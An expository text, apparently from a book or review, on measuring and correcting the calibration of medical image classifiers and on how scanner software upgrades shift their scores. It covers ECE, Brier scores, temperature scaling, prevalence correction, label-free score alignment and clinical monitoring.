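Researchers usually start with a reliability diagram. They sort the test cases by confidence into bins, often 10 or 15, and plot the share of correct answers in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. The diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few patients.

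The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a network's outputs for 100 cases fall into two bins.

| Mean confidence | Cases | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
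| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points on average. The network is overconfident in both bins here, but an underconfident network could have the same ECE because the calculation ignores the direction of each gap.

The result also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between bins. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome:

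Brier score = average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i has the disease and 0 if not. A healthy patient with a score of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the sum, and an ill patient with the same score adds 0.01. The expected Brier score is lowest when every score equals the patient's true probability, but it also improves when a network separates ill from healthy patients better, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, report both measures for this reason.

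### What a good overall figure can hide

When a disease is rare, the ECE can be low even if the high scores are badly wrong, because nearly all the cases it averages are healthy people with low scores. Suppose a network screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer. It gives 9,900 of them a score of 0.003, and 30 of these have cancer, which is almost exactly the predicted rate. It gives the other 100 a score of 0.9, and 30 of these have cancer too. The score of 0.9 is three times the actual rate, but only 1% of the women received it, so the ECE is 0.01 × 0.6, or 0.006.

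The Brier score can be used to detect this fault only by comparing it with a baseline. The network scores 0.0087, which is worse than the 0.0060 a model would score by giving everyone the prevalence. If the network gave those 100 women 0.3 instead of 0.9, its score would improve to 0.0051. A score of 0.0087 would be excellent for a disease that affects half the patients, where giving everyone the prevalence scores 0.25.

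*Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) reports the expected calibration error (ECE) of software that outlines lesions by scoring every pixel. The ECE was 0.020 over the whole image but 0.169 within the lesions, which cover far fewer pixels than the surrounding tissue.

A score that is correct on average can also be wrong for particular groups of patients. If 200 patients have a score of 0.3 and 60 of them are ill, the score matches the overall rate of disease. But if 15 of the 100 younger patients and 45 of the 100 older patients are ill, the score is twice the true risk for the younger patients and two thirds of the true risk for the older ones.

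*On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* (Dominique, Lam and colleagues, 2025) looked for such groups in the output of the program that won a 2020 melanoma-detection contest. The program, which combines 18 kinds of CNN, had a similar AUC on the contest's 10,982 test images for men (0.951) and women (0.946), and for people under 50 (0.942) and over (0.951). To test calibration, the researchers trained further models to predict the true rate of melanoma from the program's score, its internal features and details such as the patient's age, sex and hospital. They then used held-out images to check whether the predicted differences between score and true rate were real.

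The test found some groups whose scores were too high and, with much weaker evidence, others whose scores were too low. Apart from the score itself, age was the most important factor. The same was true of 603 images from a New York cancer hospital. One of the program's CNNs also receives the patient's age. Age was no longer a leading factor in that CNN's overestimates on the contest images, but it was again on the hospital's images. The researchers set the test's tolerance to zero, so it could detect even a trivial discrepancy, and the results don't show how far off any patient's risk was. The hospital's images included too few people with dark skin to test calibration for them.

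Groups can also appear to differ in calibration because the ECE is sensitive to sample size. In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a CNN on Brazilian photographs of skin lesions that included about 20 times as many light-skinned patients as dark-skinned ones. The ECE was higher for dark-skinned patients, but the difference disappeared when the researchers drew random samples of light-skinned patients as small as the dark-skinned group.

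Chance raises the ECE in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated network has a confidence of 0.7 in ten cases, it will often get six or eight right instead of seven, and the ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error. The average gap from chance alone is about 0.11 for a bin of 10 cases and 0.01 for a bin of 1,000. In simulated data, Ricci Lara and colleagues found that measures derived from the Brier score and cross-entropy were much less sensitive to sample size. Their result does not prove that the network was equally calibrated for both groups, because there were too few dark-skinned patients to reveal anything smaller than a large difference.

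### Why do networks become overconfident?

Networks give overconfident scores largely because of the cross-entropy loss used to train them. For an ill patient with logit z, the loss is ln(1 + exp(−z)). Any positive logit gives a score above 0.5, which is enough for a correct classification at a threshold of 0.5. But the loss keeps falling as the logit grows, from 0.127 at z = 2 to 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.0003 at z = 8, and it never reaches zero. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by making every logit larger in magnitude. This pushes the scores for ill patients close to 1, which matches the network's accuracy on the training images. But it gives similar scores to new images, on which it may be right only 90% of the time.

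*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) brought the problem to wide attention. Researchers in 2005 had found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class tasks. On everyday photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.9% for a small CNN of an older design and 16.5% for a newer 110-layer network. Deeper and wider networks tended to be more overconfident, as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on the same images got worse. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks can therefore get worse probabilities than one who stops earlier.

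Wrong labels make calibration harder in medicine, and *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that they also complicate correcting the scores afterwards. Developers can calibrate a network only to the labels they use. If radiologists' reports mention 80% of pneumonias and no false ones, and a developer uses the reports as labels, then patients who score 0.72 on a network perfectly calibrated to those labels have a 90% chance of pneumonia, since 80% of 90% is 72%.

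### Correcting confidence with one number

Guo and colleagues also popularised a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature.

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on labelled images that it has not trained on, and record the logits.
3. Find the value of T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on those images when the softmax uses z/T in place of z.
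4. Divide every later logit by the same T before applying the softmax.

If a network produces the logits (4, 0) for disease and no disease, its score is 0.98. With T = 2, the logits become (2, 0) and the score falls to 0.88, which is correct if 88% of such patients have the disease. A temperature below 1 makes scores more extreme, so T = 0.5 would raise the score to 0.9997. For the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Finding T takes a fraction of a second.

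In a two-class task, the score depends only on the difference between the two logits. Temperature scaling divides every difference by the same positive number, T, which keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC and the results at a threshold of 0.5 don't change. Other thresholds have to be reset to flag the same patients. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, so a clinic that used a threshold of 0.9 would have to lower it to 0.75. With three or more classes, each patient's leading class stays the same, but the order of the patients can change.

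Medical networks sometimes need a temperature below 1. *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports that three networks for classifying cells from cervical smears were all underconfident. The one CNN among them, a DenseNet-121, needed an average temperature of 0.40, which cut its ECE from 0.083 to 0.013 with no change in accuracy or AUC. Developers therefore have to measure whether a network is overconfident or underconfident before they adjust its scores.

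### Newer networks and medical images

In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested whether the 2017 findings still hold for newer networks and for medical images. They began with ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Their older models were ResNet, a CNN, and the transformers ViT and Swin. Their newer models were ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows design ideas from transformers, and the transformers BEiT and EVA.

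The newer models were more accurate but underconfident, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was higher. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. Temperature scaling easily corrected most of this error, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, slightly below ViT's 0.021 after the same scaling.

Hekler and colleagues then degraded the photographs with 19 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. The older models became increasingly overconfident. The newer ones lost accuracy too, but their ECE fell, partly because distribution shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offset some of their original underconfidence.

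This also explains how recalibration can make calibration worse. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of the shift. At the two most severe levels of corruption, it left EVA's ECE 0.018 and 0.034 higher than with no correction, and more elaborate methods also failed. On a set of real photographs chosen for their difficulty, recalibration worsened ConvNeXt's calibration. It still helped ResNet and ViT, but less than on milder shifts.

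For the medical part of the study, the researchers took ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT, all already trained on ImageNet, and trained them further on four public collections:

| Images | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 780 | Benign or malignant |
| Skin lesions | 10,015 | Seven types of lesion |
| Retinal scans (optical coherence tomography) | 109,309 | Four classes of retinal condition |
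| Children's chest X-rays | 5,586 | Pneumonia or not |

The two CNNs were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four image collections. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutional filters suit medical images because the signs of disease are often small local patterns, but they did not test this explanation. The breast ultrasound result comes from a small test set, where chance alone can inflate the ECE. The agreement across four such different collections is more persuasive than any single result.

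Recalibration worked about as well on the skin images as on everyday photographs, but less well on the other three collections. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods. When the researchers corrupted the skin images, both calibration error and the error rate rose in every model, including the newer ones. BEiT's calibration deteriorated least, while ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE. The newer models' resilience on ImageNet therefore seems to come from their extensive training on similar photographs, and it did not carry over to medical images.

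Roschewitz and colleagues found that a network's initial training greatly affects its calibration. Classifiers built on foundation models were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the difference was not due to size. This is consistent with the advantage CNNs had in Hekler and colleagues' medical tests, because all the networks compared there had prior training. A CNN trained from scratch on a small medical collection doesn't have the benefit of prior training.

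### Which methods work on medical images?

Label smoothing, one of several alternatives to temperature scaling, makes the labels less extreme during training. With a smoothing strength of 0.05 and two classes, the target for an ill patient becomes 0.975 instead of 1. The loss is then lowest at a logit difference of about 3.7, and a larger difference increases it.

Label smoothing can make a classifier underconfident. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) reports that all its classifiers of brain tumours in MRI scans, which were trained with label smoothing, were underconfident and needed temperatures between 0.58 and 0.68. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE in eight of nine runs, for instance from 0.058 to 0.035 in one modern CNN. But the Brier score on the test set stayed the same or got slightly worse, so the lower ECE does not show that the probabilities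 improved overall.

Isotonic regression, like temperature scaling, adjusts a network's scores after training, but it is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases and replaces each score with the disease rate on its step. It can correct a network that is overconfident at high scores and underconfident at low ones. However, it needs more labelled cases, and it gives patients on the same step the same probability even if their original scores differed. Guo and colleagues found it less effective than temperature scaling on most of their image collections. Hekler and colleagues found it more effective on ImageNet, but not on medical image collections, which are mostly much smaller.

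An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. When the networks disagree, the average is less extreme than the most confident network's score. However, every image has to pass through every network.

In the broadest comparison of these methods, Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical: breast density on mammograms from different scanners, chest X-rays from two hospitals, diabetic eye disease, and tissue slides with different stains. No training method consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy once the researchers corrected the scores after training. Without this correction, label smoothing combined with a penalty on very confident outputs gave the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks. Label smoothing alone was less consistent.

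For single networks, the most effective step was to add photographs of unrelated textures, about one for every ten ordinary images, to the set used to fit the correction. With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well on shifted images as a more complex method designed for them. But the addition often made calibration worse on images like those used in training, so a hospital would need some idea of which kind it had. Ensembles of three networks improved calibration with every method the researchers used. For ensembles, the best approach was to apply temperature scaling to each network before averaging, and the texture photographs did more harm than good.

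More elaborate statistical methods have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Confidence Calibration in Endoscopic Diagnosis Models*, Dehghani, Thijssen and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to separate benign from pre-malignant bowel polyps. Variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages over many runs, cut the ECE by 49% on one Dutch collection and 26% on another. However, the networks had to process each image 30 times and had a lower AUC. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on the other, the advantage did not hold, and temperature scaling gave better calibration.

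A correction that works at one hospital may not work at another. Chanda, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Temperature Scaling Calibration Effectiveness for CNNs under Varying Noise Levels*, found that temperature scaling lowered a brain-tumour CNN's expected calibration error (ECE) under five types of artificial noise, but hospitals differ in much more than noise. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes temperatures fitted on Californian chest X-rays and applied unchanged to X-rays from Boston. The changes in ECE were small and inconsistent, while the models' average confidence in their wrong answers rose. Some of that rise occurred because the temperatures were below 1, which raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike, but there was no reliable improvement in ECE to offset it. A hospital that wants to use the scores as probabilities needs to check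 them on its own patients, and again after an equipment change, which can make scores drift.

### Correcting for a different prevalence

Developers often train a network on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, because a network trained on very few cases of a disease learns little about it. If the disease affects only one in a hundred of the patients the network is later used on, its scores will be far too high. In theory, developers can correct this cause of poor calibration exactly.

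The correction is easiest to derive using odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. For an image x and a prevalence π, Bayes' theorem gives

P(disease | x) / P(healthy | x) = [P(x | disease) / P(x | healthy)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right compares how often such an image occurs among ill and healthy people. If ill patients look the same in both places, and healthy ones do too, this factor doesn't change. Only the second factor does, so

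new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

A score of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If half the training cases had the disease, the training odds were 1 to 1. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds of disease are 1 to 99, so the adjusted odds are 9 × 1/99, or 0.091, and the probability is 0.091/1.091, or about 8%. The table applies the same calculation to other scores from a network calibrated on a set in which half the cases had the disease.

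| Prevalence in use | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 8% | 50% |
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 5% | 37% |

The same problem arises between hospitals. At the pneumonia rates Zech and colleagues recorded, a calibrated score of 0.9 at Mount Sinai would correspond to about a 15% chance of pneumonia in Indiana, assuming the labels meant the same thing in both places.

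The correction adds a constant to every patient's logit, here ln(1/99), or −4.6. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 whatever the value of T, whereas the table shows that 0.5 should become 1%. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested 30 medical classification tasks, making some classes up to ten times as common as others in the test data. Calibration worsened as the imbalance grew, even with temperature scaling. When they also fitted a constant for each class and weighted the calibration cases to match the new prevalence, the calibration error stayed close to zero. On the two-class tasks, the share of wrong decisions fell by a quarter on average.

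These results are close to a best case. Godau and colleagues created the new prevalences by changing the proportions of ill and healthy patients drawn from the same collections, so the images within each group had the same characteristics before and after. Real populations can also differ within those groups. Cancers found by screening tend to be smaller than those in women who come to a clinic with a lump, so a network trained on the clinic's patients would need more than a new constant for use in screening. The correction also requires an estimate of the new prevalence, though it still worked when the researchers used slightly wrong estimates. According to the journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), developers can estimate the prevalence reliably from the data, without labelling more images.

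Few researchers make such adjustments. Godau and colleagues looked at 53 papers that used the same image collections, and only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

### What do commercial products display?

Many products, including Aidoc's triage software and qXR-Detect, don't give the doctor a probability. Others display a score, often from 1 to 10. Transpara, the CNN-based product in the MASAI trial, scores mammograms this way, and its maker set the scale so that roughly a tenth of screening examinations receive each score. A score of 10 therefore means that a woman's images are among the most suspicious tenth of those screened, not that she almost certainly has cancer.

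If 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer and about 1,000 score 10, the highest possible score, then at most 6% of the women who score 10 have cancer, even if all 60 cancers are in that group. That is still ten times the average risk, and a good reason for a second radiologist to look at the images.

Some products show a score out of 100, which doctors may read as a percentage. The score is a probability only if the maker has compared it with patients' outcomes, and only where the disease is about as common as it was among those patients. A screening programme can make this comparison itself by counting the cancers that follow each score, including interval cancers. For the top category, 1,000 examinations would give a usable estimate. If 5% of the women had cancer, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Low scores require far more data, because in a category where one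 woman in 2,000 has cancer, a sample of 1,000 would contain no cancers about 60% of the time.

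## What happens when the scanner or its software changes?

Before a mammogram reaches the radiologist, the machine's software sharpens edges, reduces noise and adjusts contrast to suit the human eye. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues explain in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) that diagnostic products usually work on these processed images because clinics rarely keep the unprocessed ones. A new machine, or a new version of its software, can therefore change the network's input even though the patients are the same. *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls this acquisition shift, a difference between images caused by the scanner or the imaging protocol. Radiologists may barely notice the shift, but it can change a network's scores substantially.

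### A preset threshold in Scotland

Researchers in Aberdeen measured the effect on Mia, an AI system from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies. Mia carries the CE mark, meaning it complies with European Union rules. The researchers describe it as a combination of several deep-learning algorithms but don't specify the type of network. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and its preset threshold was 0.1117.

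An evaluation of Mia used 55,916 routine screening examinations carried out in the Grampian region between 2016 and 2019. The screening service had recalled 5.0% of the women and found 450 cancers. Mia's AUC was 0.95, and at the preset threshold it flagged 438 of those cancers, but also 47.7% of all the women.

All five mammography machines were the same Hologic model. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from Hologic and three other manufacturers, but nobody had evaluated it on this model. The company chose a new threshold, 0.2938, using a sample of the Scottish examinations with known outcomes. When the researchers then plotted the share of women flagged each month, they found a jump at four of the machines, on different dates. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software. The fifth machine had no upgrade, and Mia had not changed.

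Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The first human reader's monthly rate stayed between 2.5% and 7.9% throughout, and their sensitivity and specificity hardly changed.

The preset threshold was already far too low for this model of machine before the upgrade. Only 10,256 of the examinations came after the upgrade, so even if Mia had flagged every one of them at that threshold, it must also have flagged at least 36% of the earlier ones.

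Kheiron finally set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after. The table shows the results on 45,444 examinations that the company had not used to choose the thresholds.

| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged, of 303 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, separate thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

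Resetting the thresholds removed 16,012 false alarms, but Mia also missed 21 more cancers. It still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader did. The screening service found 303 cancers. Another 138 were interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings, and Mia flagged 47 of these.

It is unclear which part of the upgrade raised the scores. The Aberdeen researchers call the new software version 1.8, but Mackenzie and colleagues identify it as version 1.10.0.412. That version raised the X-ray dose for thinner breasts and offered a new way of processing the skin edge and implants in the image. Mackenzie and colleagues also mention a barely visible change in sharpness.

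Such differences between machines are normal. Mackenzie and colleagues audited 498 British mammography machines and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard dose and others 150%. The audit relied on settings recorded in the image files, so it measured how much the machines vary but not how much this affects AI. AI evaluations seldom cover that variety. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, from August 2026, reports that most studies test one algorithm at one site on one manufacturer's machine.

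### How can the AUC stay high while the threshold fails?

Suppose a software upgrade adds 1 to every logit. A healthy woman's score rises from 0.08 to 0.19, and the score of a woman with cancer rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The ranking of the women doesn't change, so neither does the AUC. But the healthy woman's score is now above Mia's preset threshold of 0.1117, so she is flagged. If the clinic raises the threshold to 0.25, it will flag the same women as before the upgrade.

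If the shift pushes one healthy woman in five over the threshold, a service that screens 10,000 women gets almost 2,000 more false alarms. A shift in the opposite direction is more dangerous and easier to overlook, since the clinic would see fewer recalls and might mistake that for an improvement.

Real upgrades don't affect every image equally, so they can also change the ranking of images and lower the AUC. If a clinic runs two software versions side by side, a healthy woman imaged with the new version may also score higher than a woman with cancer imaged with the old one, and no single threshold will suit both machines.

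Choosing a new threshold from patients' outcomes takes time. The Aberdeen data contained only 66 screen-detected cancers from after the upgrade, and the researchers had to give Kheiron 35 extra positive examinations to make the new threshold more reliable. A clinic can't wait for that many cancers to be detected while its AI flags a third of the women.

### Realigning the scores without labels

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) propose a quicker correction, Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*. The method needs recent images from the new scanner but no information about who has cancer. Several of the researchers worked for Kheiron.

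1. Run the network on a reference set of images from the old scanner, and record what share of examinations falls below each score.
2. Do the same with a batch of recent images from the new scanner.
3. Match each new score to the old score that has the same share of examinations below it, using straight lines to fill the gaps between points.
4. Convert every later score from the new scanner in this way, and keep the old threshold.

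If F_old(s) and F_new(s) are the shares of examinations below a score s on each scanner, the converted score is

s′ = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

For example, if 90% of women scored below 0.30 on the old scanner and 90% score below 0.55 on the new one, a score of 0.55 becomes 0.30. The conversion keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't change the AUC.

The researchers tested the method with a ResNet-50 CNN. They chose a threshold that made sensitivity equal to specificity on Hologic mammograms, then applied it to images from three other manufacturers. Sensitivity and specificity were unbalanced on all three, and alignment largely restored the balance. Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) rose from 0.30 to 0.65 on IMS Giotto images, but stayed at about 0.60 on Siemens images and 0.64 on GE images. For Siemens and GE, alignment therefore lowered the rate of one kind of error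 but raised the other by about as much. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

From the new scanner, 250 examinations were enough, a number many screening sites collect within days. When the researchers simulated a software update by sharpening the images, alignment based on the previous two weeks' examinations soon brought the errors back into balance. They fitted a separate conversion for each machine so that an update to one would not affect the others.

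Alignment also returns calibration to its level on the old scanner, whether that level was good or poor. On one new scanner, it reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the original scanner's 0.13. An ECE of 0.13 is still poor, and much of the error probably comes from training the network on a collection in which 23% of the images were positive, about ten times the share in screening.

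### When would alignment do harm?

The method assumes that the disease is about as common among the new patients as among the earlier ones. It forces the network to flag the same share of people as before, so it treats a real rise in disease as a fault in the scanner.

A network with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% would flag 1,048 of 10,000 screened women if 60 of them had cancer. If the hospital then used it on 10,000 women with breast symptoms, 1,000 of whom had cancer, it should flag 1,800, but alignment would hold the number at about 1,048. Around 750 women whom the original threshold would have flagged would get an all-clear, including some with cancer. The danger is small within a screening programme, because if the number of cancers rose from 60 to 80 per 10,000 women, the network should flag only 16 more.

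Alignment also assumes that the network can still distinguish ill from healthy patients on the new images. If it can't, the network will miss more cancers, and alignment will hide the most obvious warning sign by returning the share of women flagged to its usual level. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. They suggest waiting a few days after detecting a shift before correcting it, so that staff can look for other explanations. Regulators would also have to agree to a device that adjusts itself.

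A hospital needs to tell whether a shift in its data comes from a new scanner or from a change in its patients. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tried to do this without labels. They compare recent images with a reference set, using both the diagnostic network's scores and a general description of each image from a second network trained without disease labels. If either comparison shows a shift, the program estimates the new disease prevalence from the scores and resamples the reference set to match it. The cause was prevalence if the images then look alike, and a change in the images themselves if they still differ.

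Both comparisons were necessary. In a test on 250 mammography examinations, the scores alone detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while nearly all the image descriptions detected at least 80%. The scores were much better at detecting changes in prevalence. The diagnostic CNN in this test graded breast density, so the figures may differ for one that looks for cancer. Some of the undetected changes may have been harmless, since a threshold keeps working as long as the scores don't change.

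With 500 images, the program correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average, across chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. It can't distinguish a new scanner from a change in the mix of patients, such as the proportion of women, because both change the images. It also raised a false alarm in about 5% of tests where nothing had changed. If each of the 498 machines in the British audit were tested monthly, staff would have about 25 false alarms to investigate each month.

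### Calibration methods that work only at home

Changing a hospital's equipment can also undo corrections to the network's probabilities. In the 2025 comparison of 420 models described earlier, Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration on familiar images conflicted with calibration on shifted ones in five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides. Their advice to apply temperature scaling before averaging an ensemble suits only shifted images, because applying it after averaging gave better calibration on familiar ones.

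One method designed for shifted images adjusts the temperature for each image according to how unusual it is for the network. When tested, it clearly helped on mammograms from different scanners, had little effect on chest X-rays, and made calibration worse in some of the tests on tissue slides.

The problem is at least as bad in newer models that learn from images and text together. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such models, some of which process the image with a CNN and others with a transformer. For each model, it ranked seven calibration methods by expected calibration error on one collection of images, then ranked them again on a different collection. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed, averaged −0.06 over 30 comparisons. A method's rank on one collection was therefore almost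 no help in predicting its rank on another.

Each comparison ranks only seven methods, so no single one proves much, but 30 comparisons with an average near zero are hard to dismiss. The changes tested were also larger than a software upgrade. In the chest X-ray test, for instance, the models went from a pneumonia collection to a COVID-19 collection. The results therefore don't show that every calibration method will fail after an upgrade, but they do mean that a hospital can't choose a method based on how it performs on the maker's own test images.

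### What can a clinic see within days?

Some signs of trouble appear almost at once, but the most important one takes years.

| Signal | Available after | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or incomplete analyses | Minutes | Lost images, broken connections |
| Distribution of scores | Days | A change in scanner, software or patients |
| Share of women flagged | Days | A threshold that no longer fits |
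| Biopsies of recalled women | Weeks | How many alarms were right |
| Interval and next-round cancers | Up to three years or more | Cancers the system missed |

Suppose a clinic screens 250 women a week and its AI normally flags 25 of them. If an upgrade triples that number to 75, one week of data is enough to rule out chance. Suppose instead that the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. At six cancers per 1,000 women, the clinic sees about 78 cancers a year, so the AI would miss about eight more. The clinic would learn of many of these eight only when the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening.

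The French company Therapixel tested one of the fast signals on its own mammography AI. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, compared the distribution of scores at four American centres with a reference distribution, using 36,581 results. The correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998, which the company took as a sign that the software was behaving as expected. The researchers suggest that a low correlation could trigger an alert, but the system showed no malfunction during the study, so the study doesn't show whether the alert would work.

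The evaluation of Mia used an early version of the software and images that are now at least seven years old, and developers have since become more careful about local thresholds. Google set a separate threshold at each of the five British services where Kelly and colleagues tested its system on old images. It then ran the system live on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites, without letting the results affect patients' care. Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, report a distribution shift between the historical images and the current ones. The researchers monitored the share of women the system flagged and adjusted the thresholds during the study. If the system had been in clinical use from the first day, the initial thresholds would have affected decisions about patients' care.

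Clinics get less help with routine monitoring. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the research, found that public agencies stress the need for monitoring but say little about which methods to use. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) advises British departments to make one named person responsible and to send regular reports to the clinical director.

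Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, in *Implementation of an artificial intelligence-based system for mammography*, describe a programme in Moscow's large health system that tested and monitored a product for over two years, covering 404,502 mammograms. The product, Third Opinion Mammograms, is based on CNNs, though one of its two parts combines a CNN with a transformer. Software logged every examination that the product did not fully analyse, and the share of these exceeded the programme's 10% limit in only one of 25 months.

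Checking the medical content was much harder. The system processed more than 6,000 examinations a month, and a single expert reviewed 80 of them, only at the beginning and end of monitoring and after updates. If the expert agrees with the AI on 80% of such a sample, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, so a moderate decline could easily go unnoticed. The programme did not follow the women to count interval cancers.

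### When the AI itself changes

The Moscow developers released six updates during the monitoring period. After each of the four that altered the network's design or core functions, the researchers repeated a test on 100 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They call this calibration testing, but it measures accuracy, not whether scores match probabilities. The AUC rose from 0.83 in the first test to 0.92 in the last, but sensitivity fell from 90% to 81% after the fifth update, then recovered to 88% after the sixth. With 50 cancers in the test, the drop amounts to four or five cases and could be due to chance.

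*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, the CNN-based product used in the MASAI trial, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. Version 2.1, available since December 2024, gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. It also gave that score to 642 more women in total, an increase of about 5%. In a service that sends every examination scored 10 to two radiologists, the update would therefore flag more cancers but also add some work.

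The share of the 200 interval cancers with the top score of 10 hardly changed, at 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one. But the update raised 23 of the cancers to that score and lowered 24 others below it.

Few clinics could repeat a study of that size for every update. British researchers tried a faster check with PERFORMS, the scheme that tests the NHS's mammogram readers each year on difficult cases with known outcomes. They gave 600 of these cases to two successive versions of Lunit Insight MMG, a commercial AI system. The AUC was 0.93 for the old version and 0.94 for the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 87.4% and 88.2% respectively, compared with an average of 79.0% for more than 1,200 human readers.

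Because the outcomes are already known, a test like this can expose a bad update before any patient is affected. But the cases contain far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the results can't predict how many women a clinic would recall. The images are also fixed, so the test can't show how the software will handle images from a new scanner or after an upgrade like the one in Scotland. To check that, a clinic needs new images from its own machines, preferably from one upgraded machine before it upgrades the rest. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that some mammography software updates can't be reversed.

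## Can a network tell when to hand a case to a doctor?

A clinic can't anticipate every scanner upgrade or unusual patient, so many researchers want a network to answer only the cases it is likely to get right and pass the rest to a doctor. This is called deferral, and it requires a measure of uncertainty that is high when the answer is likely to be wrong. The network's own score can be unreliable for this purpose because it can be close to 0 or 1 even for an image unlike anything in the training data.

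### A confident answer for the wrong organ

Softmax outputs must sum to one, so a network always divides that total among the classes it was trained on. Suppose someone gives a knee X-ray to a skin network whose only classes are melanoma, ordinary mole and wart-like growth. If the logits are 5, 1 and 0, melanoma still gets 0.976. Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so −3, −7 and −8 would give the same result. Low logits for every class might have indicated that the image belonged to none of them, but softmax discards that information. Even a blank image gets a full set of scores, because the layers add fixed constants to their sums.

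A network with a single sigmoid output has a related problem. If a chest network gives an X-ray of a foot a pneumonia score of 0.02, the software records a clear chest. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it adjusts familiar and unfamiliar images by the same rule.

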